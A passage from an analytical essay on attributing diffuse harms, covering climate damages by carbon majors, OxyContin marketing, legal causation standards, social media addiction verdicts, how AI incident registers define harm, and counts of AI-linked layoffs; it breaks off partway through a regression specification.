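The study concludes that extreme heat caused by all 111 producers' emissions cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share was $1.98 trillion, with a range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion.

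These producers' separate contributions nearly add up to their joint contribution, unlike those of underwriting and funding in the earlier example. The losses avoided by removing each of the five largest producers alone sum to about $9.4 trillion, while removing all five together avoids about $9 trillion. Damage rises almost in proportion to emissions, so it hardly matters which producer the model removes first, and the Shapley value would be close to the simple estimate. This would not hold for a harm with a threshold, such as water coming over a sea wall.

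Dividing the damage between producers and their customers is much harder. The figures for Chevron include the emissions from burning the fuel it sold. The drivers who burned that fuel were also necessary for the emissions, so a similar calculation could attribute the same damage to them. Attributing all of it to the producer may be a reasonable policy, but the climate model does not justify it.

The counterfactual baseline is also unclear. If Chevron had never drilled, other companies would probably have sold more oil. Callahan and Mankin hold the oil market constant and don't specify whether the fuel stayed in the ground or the company somehow removed the emissions. The estimate makes most sense if the company removed the emissions, because then no customer needs another supplier. Callahan and Mankin also leave out the benefits of the energy, arguing that the companies have already been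 paid for it and that a drug's benefits do not excuse a maker who fails to warn of side effects. That argument concerns what the companies owe, and an estimate of fossil fuels' net effect on the world's income would have to include the benefits.

The damage attributed to a company depends heavily on the starting date. A producer responsible for 5 percent of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion of damage if the count begins in 1850, $3.3 trillion if it begins in 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first successful projection of warming, and $2.5 trillion if it begins in 1990. Science cannot determine the right date, because it depends on when a company should have known better.

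Estimates for single events are less certain. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the central estimate of the damage from Chevron's emissions is $2.8 billion, but the range is from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The calculation also applies an average relationship between heat and growth to a single region and year that may have been unusual.

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* links producers to specific weather events. It covers 213 heatwaves and finds that 180 producers account for about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity since 1850–1900. Fourteen of them contributed as much as the other 166 together. One of the fourteen is the former Soviet Union, so a share of the harm can be traced to an emitter that no longer exists to pay for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With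 Eye to Legal Liability* (2025), few climate lawsuits had succeeded by then, and none of those had resulted in liability damages.

### OxyContin's uneven launch

Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin across the United States in January 1996. At the time, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to prescribe such drugs on special triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. For *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) obtained internal documents from lawsuits against Purdue. These included company market research with a recommendation to promote the drug only to doctors in states without the triplicate requirement.

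So states with triplicate rules received much less OxyContin. In 2000, the other states received over 2.5 times as much per person. Alpert and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare overdose deaths in the two groups. The trends were similar before 1996 and then diverged. States without triplicate rules had an extra 1.3 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people between 1996 and 2000, and an extra 7.8 between 2011 and 2017. They estimate that with triplicate rules in place when OxyContin arrived, these states would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017, and 45 percent fewer involving opioids.

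Several checks count against other explanations. Supplies of hydrocodone, a similar painkiller that the triplicate rules did not cover, were almost identical in the two groups of states. If economic despair explained the difference, suicides and deaths from alcohol-related liver disease should have followed the same pattern as overdoses, but they did not. Indiana and Michigan had abolished their triplicate rules in 1994, and overdose deaths there grew about as fast as in states that had never had such rules. This suggests that the gap came from Purdue's marketing rather than from a lasting habit of careful prescribing.

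The main weakness in the evidence is that only five states had the triplicate rules, so a few unusual states could strongly affect the result. Alpert and colleagues used a statistical method designed for small numbers of groups, and found that the result became stronger when they compared the four largest triplicate states with the four largest others. They also lacked figures for Purdue's early marketing in each state, but data for 2013 to 2016 show that the company paid doctors 44 to 71 percent more per resident in states that did not have the rules in 1996.

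The 34 percent comes from a comparison with a world in which OxyContin sold less, so it isn't Purdue's share of the blame. The triplicate states still got some OxyContin, so the drug's total effect could be larger. But other people and companies also contributed to many of the deaths. Sales of other companies' oxycodone pills rose along with OxyContin's. In 2010, Purdue replaced the original pill with one that was harder to abuse, and many users switched to heroin, which dealers later mixed with fentanyl. If a man became addicted to OxyContin in 2003 and died of fentanyl in 2016, his death may count toward Purdue's 34 percent, but it would also count toward an estimate of the deaths that fentanyl dealers caused. A lawyer for Purdue blamed the epidemic on doctors who wrote improper prescriptions and on people who supplied drugs illegally. They may well have been necessary for many of the deaths,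 but that doesn't show that Purdue's marketing was unnecessary.

### What underwriting software and social media lack

| | Fossil fuels | OxyContin | Underwriting software | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Tonnes emitted, estimated from production records | Amount supplied, from a federal database | Share of loans, but the rules were secret | Hours, often from users' own reports |
| Maker | Many, with known output | One | Two main ones | Several, often with the same users |
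| Uneven launch | None, so a climate model takes its place | Five states with low exposure for twenty years | Two groups of lenders until about 1997 | Colleges until 2006, then none |

Underwriting software, like OxyContin, had few makers and an uneven launch, but the unevenness ended sooner. The triplicate states abolished their rules by 2004, but OxyContin sales there stayed low, so Alpert and colleagues could follow the two groups through two decades of deaths. Fannie Mae adopted rules like Freddie Mac's within about three years, long before the defaults that mattered. Mortgages have no equivalent of the triplicate states, such as a group of counties that kept the old lending rules until 2008.

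Social media has an even shorter window, because Braghieri and colleagues could follow the harm for only two semesters after the one in which Facebook arrived. Social media also lacks a common unit of dose. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, so a producer's share of emissions is a fair guide to its share of the damage. TikTok accounts for about 30 percent of the time American teenagers spend on social media, but an hour of messages from friends may do much less harm than an hour of videos from strangers, or may do none. Dividing the harm by hours, much as some courts have divided liability by market share, would ignore any such difference.

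To divide the harm properly among four apps, researchers would need to know how teenagers fare with every combination of them, including none. That would take 16 groups, and most existing trials have only two. The teenagers in each group would also have to be friends with one another, or spillovers from other groups would distort the results.

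## From a population to one plaintiff: how courts decide causation

Courts have to decide on the evidence the two sides bring, because nobody will run an experiment with 16 groups of teenage friends for a lawsuit. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff wins if her claim is more likely true than not. Judges have therefore looked for a way to turn a relative risk, which describes a group, into the probability that an exposure harmed one member of it.

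### The doubling rule

Suppose that 100 people in an exposed group would have become ill anyway. If the relative risk is RR, then 100 × RR of them actually become ill, and the exposure accounts for the extra 100 × (RR − 1). For somebody picked at random from those who are ill, the chance that the illness would not have occurred without the exposure is

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

This is the attributable fraction for a group in which everybody is exposed. It passes 50 percent when the relative risk passes 2, so some courts treat a doubled risk as the point at which group evidence makes causation more likely than not. In 1995, a federal appeals court ruled against two children whose mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, largely because the evidence did not show that it more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

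In the British survey of 14-year-olds, heavy users of social media had a relative risk of depression of 2.65, which gives a probability of causation of 62 percent. If social media caused only half of the excess risk, the relative risk falls to 1.825 and the probability to 45 percent. Every depressed heavy user in the survey would then fail the doubling rule instead of meeting it.

The table shows the rule's results at different relative risks. In each row, 100 people would have been ill anyway, and damages are $100,000 per illness.

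| Relative risk | People ill | Made ill by the exposure | Probability of causation, percent | Harm caused, $ million | Damages paid, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 120 | 20 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33 | 5 | 0 |
| 2.65 | 265 | 165 | 62 | 16.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 90 | 100 |

At a relative risk of 1.5, the exposure caused 50 of the 150 illnesses, but each sick person has only a one-in-three chance of being among those 50, so nobody recovers damages. At 2.65, all 265 sick people recover damages, although 100 of them would have been ill anyway, and the company pays for 60 percent more harm than it caused.

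Diffuse harms tend to belong in the upper rows. If 20 million teenagers use a product that raises their risk of an illness from 10% to 12%, a relative risk of 1.2, the product makes 400,000 of them ill, but under the doubling rule its maker owes them nothing. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed in 1984 that victims should receive damages in proportion to the probability of causation. At a relative risk of 1.5, each of the 150 would get $33,333, and the company would pay $5 million, which equals the harm it caused. But two-thirds of the money would go to people the company had not hurt, and its actual victims would get only a third of what they lost. American courts have mostly continued to award either full damages or none.

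### Evidence about one patient

The formula applies when a court knows only that the plaintiff was exposed and became ill. Courts usually know much more. In a 1992 case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's supreme court held that a relative risk below 2 does not necessarily defeat a claim if an expert can rule out other causes in that patient.

At a relative risk of 1.5, 100 of every 150 ill people would have been ill anyway. Suppose 60 of those 100 have another recognisable cause, such as a strong family history, and none of the other 50 do. For a plaintiff without such a cause, the probability that the technology caused the illness rises from 33 percent to 56 percent (50 in 90). If doctors can recognise another cause in only 30 of the 100, it rises only to 42 percent (50 in 120). Ruling out known causes therefore works best for illnesses whose causes doctors mostly know, and depression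 often has no identifiable cause.

Defendants can use the same kind of evidence. In April 2026, Carolyn Kuhl, the judge overseeing the Los Angeles social media cases, refused to exclude evidence of alternative causes such as sexual assault (Daily Journal, *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial*, 2026). A history of assault raises the chance that a girl would have been depressed even without social media. It might also make her more vulnerable to what she encounters online, in which case both contributed to her depression.

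### Illness brought forward, illness prevented

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected in 2000 that the formula counts only extra cases and misses those an exposure brings forward. For example, a girl might become depressed at 14 because of an app, when she would otherwise have become depressed at 17. A study that counts who has been depressed by 18 would include her among the 100 who would have been ill anyway. If the app brought forward all 100 of those illnesses and caused 50 new ones, it would have harmed all 150 girls, but the relative risk would still be 1.5 and the formula would still give 33 percent.

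Greenland and Robins argue that epidemiological data cannot determine the probability of causation without assumptions about how the illness develops. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't show that a claim is probably false. This objection matters less when courts set damages, because a plaintiff whose depression began three years early has lost less than one who would otherwise never have become depressed.

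Jin Tian and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, worked out in the same year what the data can show. They define the probability of necessity as the chance that somebody who was exposed and became ill would have stayed well without the exposure. If r₁ is the rate of illness among the exposed, r₀ is the rate among the unexposed, and the two groups are otherwise alike,

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − r₀) / r₁,

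with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. For heavy users with rates of 26.5 and 10 percent, the probability lies between 62 and 100 percent. As with Ann's aspirin, the range is wide because the exposure might have protected everyone who would otherwise have been ill and harmed other people instead.

The formula behind the doubling rule gives the lower limit, which is the right answer only if the exposure never protects anybody. That is doubtful for social media, since 22 percent of teenage girls in one internal Meta study said Instagram improved their body image issues. If 100 of 1,000 girls would be depressed without a platform and 150 are depressed with it, the formula gives a probability of causation of 33 percent. But if the platform protects 40 of the 100, only 60 of the 150 would have been depressed either way, so the platform harmed the other 90 and the probability is 60 percent. For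 a given relative risk, a company's argument that its product protects many teenagers therefore also supports a higher probability that the product harmed those who became ill.

The upper limit can help a defendant when the harm is very common. If 80 percent of heavy users sleep badly and 60 percent of other teenagers do, the probability that heavy use caused a typical user's bad sleep is between 25 and 50 percent, so causation cannot be more likely than not.

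Tian and Pearl also show that combining a trial with a survey of ordinary behaviour can narrow the range greatly. In their invented example, half of 2,000 people choose to take a painkiller. Two of the takers die, and so do 28 of the others. In a trial of the same population, 16 in 1,000 die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the relative risk is 1.14 and a court applying the doubling rule would reject any claim. But at the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-takers who died account for all of those deaths, so the drug must have killed both of the takers who died.

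Real samples are never this exact, and the method needs experimental and survey data from the same population. For social media, the experiments mostly recruit adult volunteers, while the surveys cover schoolchildren.

### Claims that require less proof

American law offers plaintiffs several ways to succeed without a probability above 50 percent for a particular product and a particular person.

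California uses the substantial-factor test. Its standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. It doesn't have to be the only cause. In 1997 California's supreme court let asbestos victims win by showing that a company's product had contributed substantially to their risk of cancer, without proving whose fibres had started the tumour. Plaintiffs therefore don't have to divide the harm among joint causes or put a number on any of them. Under an optional last sentence in the instruction, however, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. In an ordinary case, jurors still have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the conduct, though they aren't asked to state how confident they are.

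Market-share liability helps a plaintiff who knows which product hurt her but not which company made it. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and many companies had sold it in the same form. In 1980 California's supreme court allowed Sindell to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 20 percent of the market would pay about 20 percent of the damages in every case, so its total payments should roughly match the harm its pills did.

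Market-share liability would do little for a teenager who blames social media, because she already knows which apps she used. She has trouble proving that any of them made her ill, and Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her injury. That is far easier to prove for DES than it is for depression, because the cancer most closely associated with DES is very rare in young women whose mothers did not take it.

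Governments can sue for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. They usually ask for money to clean up the problem, so they don't have to prove specific causation. After a trial in 2013, a California court ordered three companies that had promoted lead paint to fund its removal from homes in ten cities and counties, without requiring proof of which company's paint was in each home. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a legal product.

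Consumer-protection law can penalize a company without proof that its product caused illness. If the company misled the public about safety, the state can collect a penalty for each violation, whether or not anyone became ill. In New Mexico the maximum is $5,000 per violation, so the penalty for 75,000 violations could reach $375 million. The total depends on how a court counts violations, and two companies that told the same lie could pay the same amount even if only one of their products was dangerous.

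### Expert evidence in Los Angeles

Before a jury can hear scientific evidence, the judge decides whether the experts' methods are sound enough. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Kuhl ruled on eleven experts whom young plaintiffs hired to testify on general causation. She admitted all but one, as Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* reports, but barred them from discussing what the companies intended.

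Kuhl relied on a 2024 appeal in which a son blamed diesel exhaust for the non-Hodgkin lymphoma of his father, a railway worker. The son's expert estimated that such exposure causes between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, which is less than 0.4 percent. About 2 percent of American men develop this lymphoma during their lives, so even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, the relative risk would be only about 1.2 and the probability of causation about 16 percent. The expert nevertheless concluded that the exhaust was more likely than not a cause. The trial judge excluded the opinion because no study had established the link, but the appeals court reversed, holding that an expert may draw a causal conclusion that no published study has drawn.

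Courts still exclude some experts under this standard. In a 2023 case about a diabetes drug, an expert relied on a single trial, admitted that its finding on heart failure could have been due to chance, and left out other human studies that found no association. An appeals court agreed that his reasoning was unsound.

Several of the social media experts used the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists apply when deciding whether a correlation is causal, such as how strong the association is, whether it appears consistently, and whether more exposure goes with more harm. The companies objected that one expert, the psychologist Gary Goldfield, had lumped together all the platforms and many different disorders. A federal judge had excluded similar evidence in a case about paracetamol in pregnancy, partly because the plaintiffs there were suing over just two conditions,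 autism and ADHD. Judge Kuhl found that case different because the young plaintiffs in hers alleged a wide range of mental harm. She wrote that a general-causation expert only has to show that something can cause a type of harm, and that the evidence about a particular plaintiff comes from someone who knows that plaintiff's history.

One of the experts Kuhl admitted was the psychologist Jean Twenge, who claimed that no other explanation fits the rise in adolescent depression nearly as well as social media does. A jury could therefore hear an opinion on what caused the historical trend, even though the lawsuit did not depend on that question. The companies said that Twenge had cherry-picked studies, and they cited Orben and Przybylski's 2019 analysis as evidence against her view. But Twenge had discussed that analysis and pointed out that it found a correlation of −0.056 between hours on social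 media and wellbeing. Kuhl left the companies to raise their objections in cross-examination.

The companies' broadest argument relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They said the experts could not separate the effects of those posts from the effects of features such as endless scrolling. In one motion, they pointed out that a blank screen would not keep anybody awake. Kuhl rejected this as a misuse of the but-for test. She held that even if a girl would have been fine without the posts, the company can be liable if its design was also a substantial factor in harming her.

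Kuhl is surely right that two things can both be necessary for one harm. But jurors also have to leave out any harm that came from the company's publishing of content, which is harder than she suggests. She compares it to a woman who says that losing her job left her too depressed to go out, when she was also going through a divorce. Either event can make a person depressed on its own, but an endless feed with nothing in it harms no one, and the posts might do little harm to a girl who saw them for ten minutes a day. If the damage needed both, no evidence can show which part of it came from the design.

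Kuhl also reasons that many studies found harm regardless of what participants were looking at, which tends to suggest that universal design features caused it. That inference is weak. Suppose that one girl in ten becomes depressed because her feed fills up with dieting advice, and that the other nine are unharmed. A study that recorded hours but not content would still find more depression among users, and the harm would seem to come from the product in general.

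A judge in the parallel federal cases excluded key opinions from the companies' experts in March 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026).

### The verdict for K.G.M.

The first Los Angeles plaintiff to reach a verdict, a young woman known in court papers as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The trial lasted five weeks, and the jury deliberated for nine days. MLex reports that, according to her lawyers, ten of the twelve jurors sided with her. A civil verdict in California requires nine votes.

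Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains two questions about causation. The jury found that Meta's negligence in designing or operating Instagram and its failure to warn of the danger were each a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026), the jury also found YouTube's negligence to be a substantial factor. The questions were yes-or-no, and the jurors did not have to state how likely it was that K.G.M. would have been well otherwise, or decide anything about other teenagers.

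They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has to pay 70 percent of the total and Google, which owns YouTube, 30 percent. No existing experiment could have supplied those percentages, because nobody has measured how a girl like K.G.M. would have fared with only one of the two companies' products.

Because the finding concerns negligence, the relevant comparison is with a world in which Instagram exists and Meta has taken reasonable care over it. Withdrawal experiments instead compare using an app with giving it up. If deleting Instagram would prevent depression in ten of every hundred girls, and a more careful design would prevent it in three, Meta's negligence caused three of those ten cases. Published trials provide little evidence about the effect of a more careful design, so a jury has to rely more on documents about particular features and on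 the plaintiff's own history.

Meta and YouTube asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. In June 2026 she refused both requests and rejected their argument that Section 230 shielded them from the claims (Insurance Journal, 2026). In her decision, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, Kuhl found "substantial evidence" that Meta's design features caused harm to K.G.M. regardless of what K.G.M. had viewed or shared. This standard requires only that a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not that the judge agrees with it.

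After the June ruling, Meta's spokesperson said the plaintiffs' theory was an attempt to get round Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta appealed in July, and if it wins on those grounds, K.G.M. could lose even if every finding about causation was correct. In Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), the internet law professor Eric Goldman says the outcome of any of the test trials means little until the appeal courts have ruled.

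The next plaintiff, a boy from Florida known as R.K.C., shows how a claim can fail on specific causation before it reaches a jury. He settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta in July without receiving anything. Meta had argued that he opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts about six months before suing and spent an average of 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, said that if this was true, it would be much harder to prove that a design feature had harmed him. Neither his result nor K.G.M.'s shows whether Instagram is dangerous for most of its users, because lawyers on both sides choose which of the thousands of claims to try and which to settle.

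### New Mexico's two awards

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about child predators on Instagram and Facebook. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Researchers do not dispute that abuse by a predator is a direct harm. The jury did not have to decide whether ordinary use of Instagram makes teenagers depressed, or whether any particular child would have been safe without it.

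A second phase, without a jury, began in May. It was meant to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance and should pay to address the harm, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million, most of it for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

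The second award is closer to an attribution of diffuse harm than the first, because it ties money to the treatment that a state's young people need. But it doesn't identify which of them need treatment because of Meta, or measure Meta's share of the problem. A nuisance order is meant to pay for a remedy, so a company that caused a fifth of a problem might have to fund far more than a fifth of the services.

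### Settlements without a finding

The school district of Breathitt County, Kentucky, sued social media companies over what it had spent on pupils' mental health problems. A district doesn't have to identify which pupils the platforms harmed, but it does have to show how much of its spending the platforms caused. The case ended in a settlement, so it is still unknown whether a jury would accept an estimate of that amount.

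In August, Meta settled with 47 states for far more money. The deal cut short a trial in federal court in Oakland, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* puts the total at up to $17.1 billion and says the trial concerned whether Meta had hidden or played down its platforms' effects on minors. Meta also agreed to strengthen its child-safety measures.

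The $17 billion payment doesn't measure Meta's guilt, and outsiders can't infer from it what Meta believed about causation. A company that thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing $85 billion has an expected loss of $17 billion, and so does one that thinks it has a 50 percent chance of losing $34 billion. The chance of losing a case about concealment also depends on what executives knew and said, as well as on what the product did.

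The second Los Angeles trial also ended in settlements. Two teenagers blamed social media for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders, and jury selection in their case began in late October. Claims Journal reported on 30 October that Meta had settled with a teenage plaintiff. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that on 2 November Snap became the last of the four companies to settle. The March verdict therefore remained the only jury finding on causation in the Los Angeles litigation.

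### Whether the science supports the verdicts

Critics say the juries have gone well beyond what the research supports. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick argues that social media is not inherently harmful to children, though a small group have real problems with it. He expects lawsuits and bans aimed at everyone to hurt the many young people social media helps. He also thinks that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled content decisions as design defects to get round Section 230.

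Masnick relies heavily on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi says social media addiction has no clear diagnostic test and that researchers disagree about whether the word "addiction" fits. She thinks it does not fit most users, but she says a small number of people cannot stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, and that "maybe addiction is the right word" for them.

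This supports Masnick's complaint about sweeping claims, but it's compatible with the verdict for K.G.M. She may be one of the few, and a small average effect doesn't rule that out. If social media made 5 percent of girls worse off by two standard deviations and left everyone else unaffected, the average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations, close to what many of the studies find. Nesi herself argues that reserving the word for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable.

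Haidt and Rausch distinguish the product safety question from the historical question of what caused the rise in depression after 2012. Courts mostly deal with the first, so they can find that a product injured a user without answering the second. K.G.M.'s jury had to consider only one person, and it had evidence about her life that no survey contains, so a researcher who thinks the historical case is unproved could have voted for her without contradiction.

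The reply doesn't remove the risk of error in a single case. Most American teenagers use social media and many are depressed, so a very large number would have both in their history even if the platforms were harmless. Lawyers then select the plaintiffs whose stories are most convincing. A jury should be persuaded by evidence that would be unlikely if the link were a coincidence, such as symptoms that began after heavy use did, eased when a parent took the phone away, and returned when the parent gave it back. Even this can mislead, since a teenager may use her phone more when she starts to feel worse for some other reason.

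The reply is weakest for claims by governments and school districts. When a state asks a company to pay for treating its young people, someone has to estimate how much of that treatment the product made necessary, which depends on an attributable fraction. For heavy use and depression among British girls, that fraction was 29 percent if the whole correlation was causal and 17 percent if half of it was. A jury can find that Instagram harmed one young woman without choosing between those figures, but a state that wants Meta to pay only for the harm Meta caused has to choose.

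## What the methods imply for analysing AI incidents

A state can choose between attributable fractions of 17 and 29 percent only if somebody collected the right data years earlier. Most people who now collect data on harm from AI keep registers of incidents, as investigators do for aviation and computer security. These registers work well for harms that resemble a crash, but their definitions of an incident exclude most diffuse harm.

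### What counts as an incident

AI incidents still had no agreed definition in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The broadest of the main candidates comes from the OECD. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm includes psychological damage and financial loss, and several small incidents can add up to a serious one.

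This definition could in principle cover a housing boom, but the OECD finds its cases in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups articles that report the same event, and language models then identify which groups describe an incident. The monitor adds new articles to a case for only four days. A harm that builds up over ten years doesn't produce a burst of articles within a few days, except perhaps when somebody publishes a study of it.

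Editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, a public archive run by volunteers and researchers. They admitted early on, in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), that their definition was "eventy". Under the current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting, and must judge that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events go into a separate category called issues, which the guide defines as harms that have "yet to occur or be detected". If such a study showed that an app had already made 400,000 people ill, it would be in the same category as a paper about an attack nobody has tried.

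The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health or property, or certain other damage. Under *Article 73*, a provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, usually within 15 days of learning of the incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test and describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. The Act's category of "widespread infringement" seems closer to diffuse harm, but the draft guidance says that providers must report one only if it is also a serious incident. An amendment has since delayed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

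California and New York have narrower rules that apply only to developers of the largest models. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers catastrophes in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from "a single incident" of a few kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human supervision. Developers must also report some smaller events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies these definitions.

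| System | What it covers | Causal link | How cases arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | An event, circumstance or series of events that causes harm | Direct or indirect | News articles, sorted by language models |
| AI Incident Database | A specific event or traceable episode | The harm probably would not have happened in the same way without AI | Submissions, reviewed by editors |
| EU AI Act | An incident or malfunction with serious consequences | Direct or indirect, and a reasonable likelihood is enough | Companies report within 2 to 15 days |
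| California and New York | Mainly a catastrophe from a single incident, or an injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model | For catastrophes, a material contribution | Developers report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

The four exclude diffuse harm by requiring an event at a particular time, either in their definitions or in how they collect cases. None sets an especially high standard of causation. The EU, for example, accepts indirect effects and a reasonable likelihood of a causal link, which is less than a civil court would demand.

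Recording only incidents is reasonable if the aim is to stop a particular failure from happening again. But people also want to use incident registers to estimate risk, for example to price insurance, and that requires knowing how often people used a system without harm. By September 2024 the AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). If the number of incidents doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it twice as much, or journalists may have become more interested in it. Sorting the same reports more carefully doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

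### A register of mortgage software, 1995–2005

Suppose regulators had applied today's definitions of an AI incident to automated underwriting from the start. In 1996 they would have read about Louise Beyler, the woman in Georgia whose mortgage the software approved. She got her loan, the lender got a customer, and the software did what its designers intended. Regulators looking for a malfunction or a harmed person would have found neither, so they would not have recorded an incident.

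The register would still have had some entries. The Commission's draft guidance gives two credit examples: software that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, so that a lender refuses them a loan, and a scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. Mortgage applicants in the 1990s would surely have reported cases like these, and some of the complaints would have been justified. But all of them would have been about too little lending. A regulator relying on the register would probably have pressed Freddie Mac to approve more loans, while the harm critics now attribute to the software came from approving too many.

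A foreclosure in 2007 looks more like an incident because it has a date and a victim. It might pass the but-for test if the old rules would have kept the borrower from getting the loan. But the editor would have needed to know which system had approved the loan years earlier and what a loan officer would have decided instead. Even a complete list of such foreclosures would have left out most of the suspected harm. If looser rules raised house prices, they also hurt people who had no contact with the software, such as a buyer who paid more for a house because other bidders could borrow more.

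The reporting deadlines would not have helped either. A provider has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. But in 2021, 26 years after the software's release, economists were still discussing an early draft of the first study to compare lenders that used Loan Prospector with lenders that used Desktop Underwriter.

Routine records would have been far more useful: when the approval rules changed, which lenders used each version, and how many loans each version approved in each county. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan had to reconstruct part of this from loan sales and old lists of users. With the full record, somebody could have started comparing counties in 1997, while there was still time to change the rules.

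### Jobs lost to AI

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 American layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023. About 1,200 of them came in October 2026, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). American employers usually lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people a month, so the 208,000 are about 0.3 percent of all layoffs in the period.

Goldman Sachs's count of AI-linked layoffs resembles an incident register and has the same weaknesses. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the bank has not shown how it counts. If the bank relies on companies' own explanations, their motives affect the count. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may be replacing its call centre with software and keep quiet to avoid bad publicity.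 Even an honest explanation doesn't show how many jobs the company would have cut without AI. If a firm cuts 1,000 jobs "because of AI" but would have cut 700 of them anyway, AI caused 300 of the losses.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the layoffs with 319,000 construction jobs building data centres. The difference of 111,000 is not a sound estimate of the net jobs AI has created, because the construction figure is Goldman's estimate of jobs above the previous trend, while the layoff figure is a running total with no baseline. Many of the people laid off will also have found other work since.

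The best-known attempt to supply a baseline is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could speed up. For workers of a given age at firm f, in exposure group q and month t, their regression is essentially

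log Employment(f,q,t) = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t).

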